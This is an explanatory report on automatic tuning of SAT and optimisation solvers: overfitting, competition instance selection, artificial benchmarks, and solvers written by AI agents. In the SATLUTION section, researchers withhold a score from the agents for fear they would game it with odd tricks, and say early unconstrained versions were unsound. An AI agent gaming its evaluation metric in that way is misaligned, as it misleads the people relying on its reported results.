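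BasicILS(1), which ran each setting only once, picked a setting for SAPS on graph colouring that did worse than the default on held-out instances. BasicILS(100) found a 35-fold improvement in the same family.

### SPEAR and CPLEX

SPEAR is a SAT solver built for checking hardware and software. Its developer had tuned its 26 parameters by hand and had generated the software-verification instances himself. The default setting solved many of these instances in milliseconds but still failed to solve others after days. In 2007, Hutter, Babić and colleagues used ParamILS to tune the parameters automatically, in *Boosting Verification by Automatic Tuning of Decision Procedures*.

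In the ParamILS paper, Hutter and colleagues first tuned SPEAR on a broad collection of industrial instances from past SAT competitions. The resulting setting was 20 times as fast as the default on software verification and 1.3 times as fast on hardware verification. They then tuned SPEAR separately on each of the two families, and the speedups rose to more than 500 times on software verification and 4.5 times on hardware verification. The setting tuned for software verification solved every instance in that set within 20 seconds, while the default failed to solve several of them in a full day.

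The factor of 500 compares PAR-10 scores, so much of it probably comes from the penalties for hard instances that the default never finished. Someone whose instances all took milliseconds would have seen a much smaller improvement.

CPLEX is a commercial program for optimisation problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. It was a harder test because its maker had already put great effort into default settings that work well across many kinds of problem. Hutter and colleagues tuned up to 63 of its parameters on each of five families of instances, using half of each family for development and the other half for testing. They ran ten searches per family, each with two days of computing time, and took the setting with the best development score.

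All five of these settings beat the defaults on the held-out halves. FocusedILS cut PAR-10 from 712 to 23.4 seconds on production planning, from 64.8 to 1.19 on knapsack problems (choosing items under a capacity limit), and from 72 to 10.5 on large auctions. The improvement was about twofold on assigning jobs to machines. The production-planning set had only 50 development instances and the knapsack set 60, far fewer than in the SAT experiments. So few were probably enough for production planning because every instance in that family has exactly 181 variables and 180 constraints.

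One of the ten FocusedILS searches on the knapsack family chose a setting that solved no held-out instances. Its PAR-10 was 3,000 seconds, against 64.8 for the default. To save time, the program stopped any setting that took more than twice as long as the best one so far, and in this search it stopped runs so early that none succeeded. Choosing among the ten searches by development score avoided the bad setting without using the held-out half.

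### The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge

The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge, held in 2013 and 2014, is better evidence than papers that introduce a tuner, because researchers have an interest in showing where their own tuner works. In the challenge, outside developers submitted the solvers, each with a list of its parameters and their permitted values, and the organisers published the result for every solver on every family of instances. The organisers tuned each solver separately for each family, then ranked the solvers by how many held-out instances they solved within five minutes each (Hutter, Lindauer and colleagues, 2017, *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)*).

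Every family had at least 250 development and 250 held-out instances, and the organisers kept the choice of families secret until the results came out. They tuned the solvers with ParamILS and SMAC in 2013 and added GGA in 2014. Each tuning method ran for two days on four or five processor cores for each solver and family. From the settings these runs returned, the organisers chose the one that scored best on the full development set and ran only that one on the held-out instances. The tuning in 2014 took 2,880 days of processor time.

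The gains varied enormously. These are some of the 2014 results:

| Solver | Instance family | Held-out instances | Timeouts, default | Timeouts, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbSAT | Random formulas, five entries per clause | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Clasp | Placing rooks on a chessboard | 351 | 81 | 0 |
| Clasp | Testing whether two graphs are the same | 351 | 43 | 9 |
| Clasp | Hardware model checking | 302 | 44 | 30 |
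| Lingeling | Circuit Fuzz (randomly generated circuits) | 302 | 30 | 18 |
| Lingeling | IBM hardware verification | 302 | 69 | 69 |
| Clasp | LABS (a puzzle about binary sequences) | 351 | 87 | 93 |

How much a solver gained from tuning depended largely on how poorly its default settings suited the instance family. Lingeling's developer had chosen its defaults using hardware-verification instances similar to IBM's, and tuning achieved almost nothing on the IBM instances. A large speedup over the default may therefore be due more to poor default settings than to the quality of the tuner.

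The published results from both years cover 162 solver-family pairs. Tuning reduced the number of held-out timeouts in 85 of them, left it unchanged in 71 and increased it in six. In many of the unchanged cases, the solver either solved every instance before tuning or could solve none with any setting. Increases or decreases of one or two timeouts may be noise, but the results make it unlikely that tuned settings generally fail on new instances.

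Tuning changed the rankings a lot. With default settings, Lingeling would have won the 2014 track for puzzle-like instances with 115 timeouts, and Clasp would have come fifth with 211. After tuning, Clasp won by 102 timeouts to 109. In the track for satisfiable random formulas, ProbSAT rose from fourth to first as its timeouts fell from 284 to 4. CSCCSat2014, which had the fewest timeouts with default settings, went from five to eight and came third.

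The tuning budget also affects which solver wins. In another 2014 track, Clasp, with 75 parameters, beat a solver with only one. On one family in that track, the tuner took nearly three hours to find a configuration better than Clasp's default, so the other solver might well have won with a shorter budget.

The clearest loss was for Clasp on LABS, which the organisers investigated afterwards. Part of the problem was too little tuning. Tuners compare settings on a growing subset of the development instances, and here two days were not enough to reach all of them. The chosen setting was worse than the default even on the full development set, with 87 timeouts instead of 86. The organisers then ran SMAC 32 times for ten days each. The new setting had 83 timeouts on the development set but 88 on held-out instances, one more than the default.

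To find out why the improvement did not carry over, the researchers tested 100 random settings of Clasp on LABS and on the rook puzzles. About 20% beat the default on the rook puzzles, but none did on LABS. Across all 100 settings, the correlation between development and held-out scores was 0.98 or more in both families. Among the best 20 settings, it was still 0.98 for the rook puzzles but only 0.49 for LABS.

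The second figure matters more because a tuner has to choose among the best settings. Terrible settings do badly on any sample of instances, so a handful of them can produce a high overall correlation. Among good settings, the true differences may be smaller than the noise, in which case most of the winner's lead is luck.

### Seeds, time limits and machines

Eggensperger and colleagues extend the idea of over-tuning to anything that stays fixed during tuning and changes afterwards, such as the random seed. Many researchers fix the seed so that others can reproduce their results, but a tuner may then find a setting that happens to work well with that seed. Eggensperger and colleagues repeated the 2007 experiment on a single instance with SMAC in place of ParamILS, using 1, 10 or 100 fixed seeds, and tested the resulting settings on 1,000 other seeds. With one seed, SMAC quickly reached the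 best development score, but the setting did poorly on the other seeds. With 10 or 100 seeds, progress was slower but held-out results were better. SMAC's normal procedure, which adds seeds for promising settings as it goes, was fast and the most reliable.

Eggensperger and colleagues would not expect a setting that fails with new seeds on the same instance to work on new instances. New seeds also take no effort to obtain, unlike new instances. They advise against letting the tuner choose the seed as if it were a parameter.

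Time limits can have the same effect. A tuner that stops every run after 300 seconds can't learn what would have happened later. Hutter and colleagues saw this with the fifth CPLEX family, a set of problems from RNA research. With the 300-second limit used in tuning, the new setting cut PAR-10 on held-out instances from 969 to 525 seconds, but this advantage did not carry over when they allowed an hour per instance.

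In other cases the gains held under a much longer time limit. The five SAT and auction experiments in the first table used a limit of five seconds per run. Hutter and colleagues also tested settings that FocusedILS had found under that limit, this time allowing an hour per run. On instances that both the tuned and default versions of SAPS could solve, the tuned version was 3,540 times as fast on graph colouring and 416 times as fast on Latin squares.

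The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge tested this more broadly by rerunning its 2014 industrial track with the SAT Competition's limit of 5,000 seconds, using settings tuned with a limit of 300 seconds. All six solvers still solved more instances than with their defaults, but tuning removed only 43 timeouts across the six, compared with 94 under the short limit. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since the defaults also solve more instances when they have more time. Clasp fell from third place under the short limit to last under the long one.

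Tuning results also depend on the machine, because SAT solvers rely heavily on how fast a processor can fetch data from its cache. Eggensperger and colleagues tuned three solvers on the Circuit Fuzz family, once on rented Amazon servers and once on a university cluster with a smaller cache. On the Amazon servers, a version of MiniSat came first, with a PAR-10 of 187 against 215 for Clasp. On the cluster, Clasp came first, with 193 against 205. When they ran the solvers on the cluster with the settings tuned on Amazon's servers, the MiniSat version came last of the three.

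This is weaker evidence than the experiment with seeds. Eggensperger and colleagues took the best of 12 searches for each solver and machine, and they warn that a rerun might give different numbers. They could not afford to repeat the whole experiment on Amazon's servers. The evidence still justifies a quick check on the machine that will run the solver.

### Homogeneous and mixed instance sets

Tuners work best on what Eggensperger and colleagues call *homogeneous* sets, in which settings that do well on some of the instances also tend to do well on the others. On mixed sets the gains shrink for two reasons, and a small example shows both. Suppose Finch has to solve equal numbers of hardware and timetable instances, and its default takes 1,000 seconds on each. There are three other settings:

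| Setting | Hardware | Timetables | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A | 500 | 1,800 | 1,150 |
| B | 1,800 | 500 | 1,150 |
| C | 900 | 900 | 900 |

Tuning for one kind of instance can halve the running time. For the mixture, the best available setting, C, saves only 10%. Overfitting does not cause this difference, and more data would not remove it.

The second reason is noise. If the tuner compares A with C on five random instances, there is almost a one-in-five chance that at least four are hardware instances. Setting A then averages 760 seconds or less and beats C, although A is worse than the default on the full mixture. Setting B has the same chance of winning by luck. Five instances from a homogeneous set would be much less misleading. Eggensperger and colleagues suggest that 50 development instances may be enough for a homogeneous set, while a mixed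 one needs at least 300 and preferably more than 1,000.

Instances with a common origin can still be heterogeneous. Eggensperger and colleagues were surprised to find that the LABS instances behaved like a mixed set, even though they all encode the same puzzle.

Tuning SPEAR on the broad competition collection gave smaller speedups than specialised tuning, at 20 and 1.3 compared with 500 and 4.5. Tuning on a mixed set can still improve performance on a mixed set of new instances. In the first round of the 2007 SAT Competition, SPEAR's default version solved 82 instances and ranked 17th, the tuned version solved 93 and ranked eighth, and a further tuned version solved 99 and ranked fifth.

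In the best-known failure, the reconstructed experiment with Lingeling, tuning on the easier part of a mixed industrial collection did not improve performance on the hard part. Two other results suggest that difficulty alone was not the cause, since settings tuned on easier instances did well on test sets that included harder ones. In 2007 Hutter and colleagues tuned SAPS on part of a set of 213 graph-colouring instances that typically took it five to ten seconds, then tested it on 500 instances drawn from the whole family. Its average time on the test instances fell from 263 seconds to 0.43. Hoos and colleagues report a similar case with sat13, a solver by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. ParamILS found a setting 1.4 times as fast as Knuth's own on a varied set of instances, some more than a thousand times harder than those used for tuning.

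The graph-colouring instances were fairly homogeneous, so what worked on the easy ones also worked on the hard ones. The Lingeling instances came from many sources, so the hard ones differed from the easy ones in more than difficulty. This is the most likely explanation for the different results, but nobody has tested it by changing one factor at a time. The success of sat13 on a varied set also shows that mixed instances are not always an obstacle.

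When no single setting suits every instance, using several can help. In 2016 and 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission bought back radio spectrum from broadcasters for more than $10 billion, and had to check repeatedly whether the remaining stations would still fit into the remaining channels. The best solver with default settings solved 80% of representative test cases within a minute. Running the best 20 solvers in parallel raised that only to 82%. Researchers then used SMAC to build a set of eight complementary tuned solvers, which together solved 96%.

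## Did solver competitions reward progress that carried over to other problems?

Over the long run, solver competitions did reward progress that carried over to other problems. Modern SAT solvers solve far more instances than solvers from twenty years ago when run on the same computer, and newer competition winners usually beat older ones even on instances that are new to both. Rankings within a single year are less reliable because they depend on the mix of instances. Settings tuned on one family of instances can also perform worse than the default settings on another family.

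A yearly competition works like a slow version of the loop that tuners use. Teams submit solvers, the organisers score them, and other teams build on the successful ones, whose code is public. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) plots 22 solvers from the main track. Twelve, including the top three, have names containing "Kissat", after a solver from Armin Biere's group. If the instances never changed, the whole field could gradually tune its solvers to them.

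### How the SAT Competition chooses its instances

Early contests relied more on known instances. SAT-Race (2006), a contest for industrial problems, took its instances mainly from past competitions, so developers could tune on much of the pool in advance. It kept an instance only if at least one of the previous year's top ten solvers could solve it, which meant a new method got no credit for solving one that all ten had failed on.

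By 2023 most of the instances were new. Balyo, Heule and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of SAT Competition 2023*, include a description of the selection:

1. Nineteen authors submitted 654 files, of which 636 were unique.
2. The organisers ran MiniSat, an older solver, for one minute on each instance and removed the 39 that it solved.
3. They removed instances that seemed to differ only in the names of their variables or the order of their clauses. This left 527.
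4. They drew 306 of these at random, with at most 20 from any author.
5. They added 94 older instances, chosen so that the full set of 400 had equal numbers of formulas known to be satisfiable and unsatisfiable.

Two authors had supplied 230 of the 527 remaining instances (44%), mostly from two or three families. Without the limit of 20, a solver that happened to suit those families would have had a large advantage. After the draw, the two authors accounted for 40 of the 306 instances.

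The organisers give novelty, difficulty and diversity as their reasons for these rules and do not mention tuning, but replacing the instances also limits how much a team can gain by tuning to last year's set. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) put the share of new instances in recent years at 75% or more. The 2025 set fits that figure only if "new" includes unused instances from earlier years. According to Codel and colleagues, it had 184 new submissions, 116 older submissions that no competition had used, and 100 instances from a special anniversary track. Anyone who uses the 2025 set as a held-out test, as Yu and colleagues did for their agent-written solvers, should therefore check which instances were already available.

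SAT Competition (2026) published its instance selection program in March, with the previous year's submissions as test data. New instances were due on 19 April and solvers a week later. Developers could study the selection procedure in advance, but they could be sure of knowing only the new instances they had submitted themselves.

The 20 instances a team submits could still help its own solver. At least ten must be neither too easy nor too hard, and SAT Competition counts an instance as too hard if the team's own solver cannot solve it within an hour. A team can therefore submit problems that suit its solver. In the most extreme case, the organisers use all 20 in a set of 400, the team's solver finishes them instantly, and a rival solves none of them. PAR-2 counts each unsolved instance as 10,000 seconds, so this alone would put the team 500 seconds ahead of that rival on average (20 × 10,000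 / 400), compared with the winner's lead of 159 seconds in 2025. Every team has the same opportunity, so much of this advantage should cancel out.

The rules also ban pure portfolios, which run two or more core solvers by different groups, from every track except the cloud track. Each person can co-author at most four sequential solvers in the main track, which limits how many variants one group can enter in the hope that one does well by chance.

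### How existing solvers and limits shape the test

New instances depend partly on old solvers, because people use existing solvers to decide which instances are interesting. In 2023, the submitters of a family of formulas based on Bitcoin mining ran CaDiCaL, a leading solver, and chose 20 instances, of which it solved seven within 5,000 seconds and timed out on the other 13. The MiniSat filter removes instances on which an old solver does well, so the remaining set exaggerates how much newer solvers have improved.

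Developers also build numbers from their own experiments into their solvers. One 2023 entrant, Cadical_rel_Scavel, is less strict about deleting a learned clause when the share of original clauses behind it is between 0.108 and 0.328, a range its developers based on tests. That range may work well on all kinds of formulas or only on those in the tests, and the solver's description gives no held-out results that would show which.

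Time limits, memory and the scoring rule have similar effects. In 2025 the main track moved from machines with 128 gigabytes of memory to a cluster with 30 gigabytes, and several runs crashed on huge formulas or proofs. An "unsatisfiable" answer counts only if a separate program can check the proof within 45,000 seconds, so a method that finds answers quickly but writes very long proofs may get no credit. A different time limit can also change the ranking, as it did in the Configurable SAT Solver Challenge.

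The results of the Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) show how much a solver's rank can depend on the scoring rule. Pseudo-Boolean problems consist of inequalities such as 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ ≥ 4, in which every variable is 0 or 1. One hybrid solver solved 354 of 585 optimisation instances, the second-highest number, but came sixth on PAR-2, which also takes running time into account. It took about 700 seconds on average for the instances it solved, while the PAR-2 runner-up solved 348 and took about 150. For someone who can wait an hour for an answer, the sixth-placed solver may be the better choice.

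### How SMT-COMP and the pseudo-Boolean competition limit tuning

SMT solvers extend SAT solving to formulas about numbers, arrays and other kinds of data. Their yearly contest, SMT-COMP, takes its instances from a public library, so it cannot rely on surprise. Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, set out the rules. In the track where solvers answer one question per instance, the organisers first remove every instance that all solvers solved in under a second in the 2018–2024 contests. For each type of formula, the number they then select depends on how many instances, n, the library has:

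$$k(n) = \begin{cases} n & \text{if } n \le 300 \\ 300 & \text{if } 300 < n \le 600 \\ n/2 & \text{if } 600 < n \le 1000 \\ 500 + (n-1000)/10 & \text{if } n > 1000 \end{cases}$$

A type with 800 instances contributes 400, and one with 21,000 contributes 2,500. For types with more than 600 instances, the organisers first pick one at random from each new family, so that old instances cannot crowd out the new ones. The random seed combines numbers supplied by the entrants with a stock-market index value from after the solver deadline, so nobody can predict the selection while working on a solver, and the organisers cannot steer it towards a favourite.

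SMT-COMP also *scrambles* each instance, changing the file slightly without changing the problem, so that a solver cannot recognise it and look up a stored answer or strategy. Under the rules, relying on features that identify a particular instance is cheating. But scrambling does not prevent ordinary overfitting, because a restart rule chosen for how well it works on one family in the library will work just as well on scrambled instances from that family.

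The 2026 contest drew its instances from the previous year's version of the library so that all participants would have the same exposure to them. This goal differs from the SAT Competition's, and teams could still tune their solvers on the pool from which the test instances came.

Under another new rule, a solver derived from another group's work can win a division only if its PAR-2 score is at least 10% better than the original solver's. Winterer and colleagues want the credit for marginal changes to go to the original solver. Like the margin in Blum and Hardt's ladder, the rule also prevents a variant from winning when it is only slightly ahead by luck. For comparison, the 2025 SAT Competition winner was 6.5% ahead of the runner-up on PAR-2.

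The pseudo-Boolean contest limits the influence of any one source of instances. It selects 10 or 15 instances per domain and takes at most 5% of the total from any one submitter. In 2026 it also capped easy instances at 20%. An instance counted as easy if five reference solvers all solved it within 60 seconds. Three of the five solvers were those that had contributed most to the best combined result in 2025, and the other two were the lowest-ranked general-purpose solvers. By this standard, 35.5% of the available decision problems (which ask only whether a solution exists) and 15.4% of the optimisation problems were easy.

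The organisers of the 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition did not check new instances for difficulty. They had planned to remove some instances from series that repeat the same problem at increasing sizes, but they could not identify these series in time (*Benchmarks selection*, 2026). The 2025 check for duplicates compared only file checksums (*Benchmarks selection*, 2025), so it missed copies with renamed variables or reordered constraints. The SAT Competition's 2023 method was designed to catch such copies.

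DivingFalconSolver, an openly specialised 2026 entrant, can only solve the market split problem. Its developer also submitted 156 market split instances, but the selection rules allowed only a few of them into the test. The solver attempted nine instances, solved five and came last of the 45 solvers in the optimisation ranking. If all 156 had gone into the test, the solver might have looked much better without being any more useful for other problems.

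### Old and new solvers on the same instances

Replacing the instances makes it hard to measure progress from one year to the next. The SAT Competition winner solved 327 instances in 2025 and 276 in 2026, but the drop does not show that solvers got worse, because the instances were different. Measuring progress requires running old and new solvers on the same instances.

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 instances. The table gives the number solved.

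| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New solvers on the old computer solved 94 instances on average, and old solvers on the new computer solved 80. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware. When both ran on the 2019 computer, every new solver solved at least twice as many instances as the best old one.

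The ranking within each generation depended on the computer. MapleSat19 was the best modern solver on the new machine and the worst on the old one. Among the old solvers, siege went from last to first. A solver's rank therefore depends partly on the hardware its developers had in mind.

Some of the progress measured in this experiment may be overfitting. The instances came from contests in 2009 and 2012, after the old solvers were finished but before the modern ones, and researchers have often used this set for tuning. The developers of the modern solvers could have worked with these instances, which the developers of the old ones had never seen. Fichte and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for other solvers or test sets. They could not use many of the newer competition instances because these were too large for the old computer.

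A better test is to run a series of old winners on instances that came after almost all of them. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) ran past competition winners on the 400 instances from 2022 and on sets from several earlier years. Their charts cover 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022, and the legends appear to list them by the number of instances solved. In the version of the chart for the 2022 instances that Biere showed in a talk, the order is almost exactly chronological, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between a solver's year and its place. The ten winners from 2011 to 2020 appear in exact order of release.

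Most of these instances were new, so the developers of the 2020 winner had no more chance to tune on them than the developers of the 2011 winner. If solvers had improved each year mainly by fitting known instances better, the newer ones should have lost much of their lead on these instances. The size of the lead is less certain, because people chose the new instances with modern solvers in mind.

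The solvers also rank in close to chronological order on much older instances. In *SAT Competition All Time Winners on SAT Competition 2002 Benchmarks* (2023), the correlation is 0.96, so the newer solvers did not improve on recent problems by getting worse on old ones. But there are more exceptions. Lingeling from 2013 ranks above the 2018 winner, and Glucose from 2011 ranks above the winners from 2014, 2015 and 2016. The 2019 winner ranks first on the 2002 instances but fourth on the 2022 instances.

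### How much the ranking depends on the instances

Solvers have improved over ten years on almost any set of instances, but the small differences between one year's best solvers often don't carry over from one set to another. In the 2025 main track, AE-Kissat-MAB won overall and was far ahead on satisfiable instances, with a PAR-2 of 716 seconds against 1,397 for the runner-up. On unsatisfiable instances, it solved 154 and was not in the top three. CaDiCaL-SC2025 won on those instances, solving 161, but did not reach the overall top three. A company that checks chip designs may mostly have unsatisfiable formulas, since a satisfying assignment often represents a bug, so it might do better with CaDiCaL-SC2025 than with the overall winner.

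The 2026 pseudo-Boolean contest had a more consistent winner, Local-PB, which came first on both decision and optimisation problems. The order below it differed a lot between the two categories. UWrMaxSat-SCIP was second on optimisation but 14th on decision problems, and SCIP-NaPS was third on optimisation but 15th on decision problems. The organisers advise against taking the rankings too seriously, because they depend on which instances are chosen.

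Year-to-year changes in results are harder to interpret because both the solvers and the instances change. A combination of Kissat and Satsuma, a tool that detects symmetries in formulas, was not among the top three in 2025, but a newer version won in 2026. The developers may have improved it, or the 2026 instances may have had more symmetries. Running both versions on both years' instances would separate the two explanations.

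Competitions also test only one way of using a solver. In the main track, the solver gets a single formula and up to 5,000 seconds. Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *Assessing Progress in SAT Solvers Through the Lens of Incremental SAT*, point out that most practical applications instead run a solver on many formulas, often *incrementally*, meaning that the solver reuses what it learned from one formula on the next, slightly different one. A long simplification step at the start may save time on one hard formula but waste it when a program makes thousands of short queries.

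### Can artificial instances replace real ones?

Real industrial instances are scarce, and many are too large for repeated experiments. Developers would like to generate unlimited artificial ones and tune on those, but this helps only if the improvements carry over. Bayless, Tompkins and Hoos (2014), in *Evaluating Instance Generators by Configuration*, propose a direct test: tune a solver on the artificial instances, run it on the real ones, and compare it with the best known setting for the real ones. If S is the artificial set, T the real target set and c the cost, their *Q-score* is

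$$Q_T(S) = \frac{c(\theta_T^*, T)}{c(\theta_S^*, T)}$$

Here θ*ₛ is the best setting for the artificial instances and θ*ₜ is the best for the real ones. Both settings are evaluated on the real instances. Suppose the invented solver Finch needs 100 seconds per real instance with the best known setting and 400 seconds with the setting tuned on artificial instances. Its Q-score is 100/400, or 0.25. A score of 1 means that the setting tuned on artificial instances works as well on the real ones as the best known setting.

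Nobody knows the best possible settings, so Bayless and colleagues used the best they could find. They tuned Lingeling and SPEAR with both ParamILS and SMAC. For each combination of solver, tuner and development set, they ran ten searches of two processor days each and kept the setting with the best development score. They used PAR-10 as the performance measure and left out target instances that no setting could solve, because these would add the same penalty to the numerator and denominator of every Q-score and push it towards 1.

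They tested four kinds of artificial instances:

- **3-CNF:** random formulas with three entries per clause, included as a control because they are known to differ from industrial ones.
- **Double-Powerlaw:** formulas designed to share statistical properties with industrial instances.
- **Circuit-Fuzz:** random circuits from a program for finding bugs in solvers. Most were trivial, so the researchers generated 10,000 and kept only the 387 that took Lingeling at least a second.
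- **Ensemble:** formulas that ask for a circuit computing several functions at once.

The real targets were hardware verification, software verification and a mixed industrial set from the 2008 SAT Race. These are the Q-scores on the mixed set:

| Tuned on | Lingeling, ParamILS | Lingeling, SMAC | SPEAR, ParamILS | SPEAR, SMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-CNF | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Double-Powerlaw | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
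| Circuit-Fuzz | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Ensemble | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Real hardware verification | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Real software verification | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Race qualifying instances | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| No tuning (default) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Bayless and colleagues call the Ensemble instances moderately effective, but comparison with the last row is a stricter test. Lingeling performed worse on the mixed set after tuning on any of the artificial sets than it did with its default settings. SPEAR improved slightly when tuned on the Circuit-Fuzz instances with either tuner, and when tuned on the Ensemble instances with one of them. Lingeling's defaults were already well adapted to competition instances, so changing them could do more harm than changing SPEAR's.

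Tuning on artificial instances reached a Q-score above 0.75 only twice across all three targets, and neither success recurred with the other solver or the other tuner. The formulas designed to look industrial did worse than the purely random control in seven of 12 comparisons. These industrial-looking formulas have 500,000 variables and 1.3 million clauses, but MiniSat typically solved them after fewer than 100 contradictions, while a real instance of medium difficulty takes tens or hundreds of thousands. Tuning on the artificial formulas therefore gave almost no information about how a solver should learn from contradictions, which is most of what it does on real instances.

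Real instances from the wrong family can be just as misleading. With its default settings, SPEAR solved 277 of 290 hardware-verification instances. After tuning on software verification, it solved all 302 held-out software instances but only 224 or 190 of the hardware ones, depending on the tuner. This is distribution shift with almost no selection noise, since the gain on new software instances was real and very large.

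A Q-score depends on how well the tuner searched as well as on the development instances, because each score comes from the single setting the tuner chose. A low score therefore does not always mean that the instances were unsuitable. ParamILS and SMAC tuned Lingeling on the same qualifying instances, yet one result scored 1.00 on the mixed set and the other 0.44. A pattern that repeats across solvers and tuners, as with Double-Powerlaw, is much stronger evidence about the instances than any single score.

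### What researchers proposed at Dagstuhl in 2025

In October 2025, people from 15 competition series in automated reasoning met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues report in *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning* that the participants found no universal method for fair and lasting evaluations. A panel on benchmarks warned that many sets come from a few contributors or favour problems on which current tools already do well. Repeated use of small or unrepresentative sets encourages overfitting, and different mixes of instances produce different rankings.

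The problem is especially severe in automated planning, where a program has to find a sequence of actions in an unfamiliar setting, or domain, such as a new kind of delivery network. Speaking about the International Planning Competition, Malte Helmert called a domain effectively "burned" once a contest has used it. The contest is meant to test how well planners adapt to domains their developers have never seen, so the organisers have to invent new domains every time, not just new instances from old ones.

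The panel recommended rotating the instances and asking participants to bring their own, as the SAT Competition does. Its members also wanted the field to treat collecting good instances as research that earns publications and credit. One participant, Daniel Le Berre, started a project to make contributing instances easier. The panel also said organisers should state what their set is supposed to represent, give the reasons for their selection, and publish complete results, including negative ones.

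Other speakers proposed ways to learn more from a competition than which solver won. Kate Smith-Miles presented a way to place instances on a two-dimensional map according to their measurable features. Gaps in the map show which kinds of instances a benchmark lacks, and a program can then try to generate instances to fill them. Lars Kotthoff proposed scoring each solver by how much it adds, on average, to different groups of other solvers. A near-copy of last year's winner would get little credit, while a solver that is mediocre overall but solves a few families of instances that no other solver can would get more.

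The panel also expected problems with solvers written partly or entirely by generative AI. It preferred special tracks to strict bans, and the 2026 SAT Competition took that approach. The panel did not settle how to reduce overfitting in ways that are both effective and practical for organizers and entrants.

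## Do solvers written by AI agents keep their advantage on unseen instances?

In most published tests, solvers that AI agents wrote or improved still beat existing solvers on unseen instances. The advantage can shrink or disappear against a well-tuned solver. Some of the new solvers also exceeded memory limits or returned no valid answer on unseen instances.

### SATLUTION on the next year's instances

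SATLUTION, NVIDIA's agent system, started from five solvers, including the winner of the 2024 SAT Competition. Yu and colleagues also gave the agents written rules. Without these rules, many early versions had been unsound or slower. They explained the basics of SAT solving, required a proof for every "unsatisfiable" answer and banned optimisations for particular instances. Each of the 70 cycles produced a new version, which had to pass two checks before it could run on the 400 instances from 2024. The first ran it on 115 very easy formulas to catch crashes and obvious errors. The second used a larger set of formulas with known answers and verified every assignment and proof. A version that then beat the current best replaced it.

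The agents received the number of satisfiable and unsatisfiable instances solved, the number solved within various time limits, and memory use. Yu and colleagues withheld the PAR-2 score for the first 33 cycles because they feared that the agents would find odd tricks to improve it. During the early cycles, when the main measure was the total number of instances solved, the agents mostly made the solver better at unsatisfiable instances. Once they could see PAR-2, they switched to speeding up satisfiable ones, even though the set of instances stayed the same.

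The agents often got stuck when running fully automatically, so the researchers stepped in to deal with wrong answers and memory errors, and in later cycles the researchers chose the general strategy. The whole process cost less than $20,000, most of it for the 90,000 processor hours of testing.

By about cycle 50, SATLUTION's solver was better than the 2025 competition winner on the 2024 instances, but that is a development result. For a held-out test, Yu and colleagues ran three SATLUTION solvers on the 400 instances from 2025. They solved 347, 345 and 344, while the official winner, AE_kissat2025_MAB, solved 334 and the runner-up 331 on the same machines. (In the competition itself, those two had solved 327 and 321.)

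The way Yu and colleagues picked the three solvers affects how far the lead of 13 instances can be trusted. They call these solvers the top three in their results section but give no criterion. If they ranked the versions by 2024 scores, the 2025 instances are a clean held-out test. But if they ran many versions on the 2025 instances and reported the best, those instances became development instances and the winner's curse applies.

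For a rough estimate, assume that all 70 versions are equally good and that each has 40 instances on which it has an even chance of success. The number of instances solved then has a standard deviation of √(40 × ¼), or about 3.2, and the best of the 70 would solve about eight more than the average version. On these assumptions, luck could explain more than half of the lead but not all of it. The score of AE_kissat2025_MAB is probably slightly inflated too, because it was the official winner on these same instances, and this would make the lead look smaller.

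The 2025 instances were new to the agents, but many of the problem types probably were not. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) uses a public database that sorts 31,809 formulas from more than 20 years of competitions into only 189 families, so two consecutive years are likely to share many families. Yu and colleagues report that SATLUTION did best on both satisfiable and unsatisfiable instances, but they do not separate families the agents had seen from those they had not. The test is therefore good evidence that the gains carry over to the next competition, but weaker evidence that they carry over to a new kind of problem.

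Yu and colleagues describe the 2025 winners as human-designed. But according to Green and colleagues, the developers of AE_kissat2025_MAB had also used language models to optimise existing solver code, so the comparison was between two sets of AI-assisted solvers. In one respect, AE_kissat2025_MAB's official win is better evidence than SATLUTION's test, because entrants had to submit their solvers before they knew which instances the organisers would use, and each person could co-author at most four solvers. The SAT Competition listed no separate category for AI-made solvers that year, so AE_kissat2025_MAB won against all other entrants. It is unclear how much of its lead came from the language model's changes, because it builds on Kissat, which was already strong.

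### The 2026 competition

Agent-written solvers entered the 2026 SAT Competition and won in some categories. Green and colleagues report that a general-purpose solver built from more than a hundred of their agent-written prototypes "won the SAT track". They name satsuma-iter+kissat as the overall winner, so "SAT track" probably refers to a ranking on satisfiable instances. Under the competition's rules, a solver flagged as AI-generated could win only the AI awards.

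机器之心's *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军* (2026), a promotional article on a Chinese technology news site, reports on a team from Huawei and the Huazhong University of Science and Technology. The team came first on satisfiable instances in the AI category of the 2026 SAT competition's parallel track, where solvers use many processor cores at once. The article says that the team's system improves stably on all kinds of unseen data, but it gives no scores. It also says that AI-tuned solvers had to beat the best non-AI solver to receive an award. The organisers' published rules contain no such condition and promise an award to the best AI-tuned and AI-generated solver in each track.

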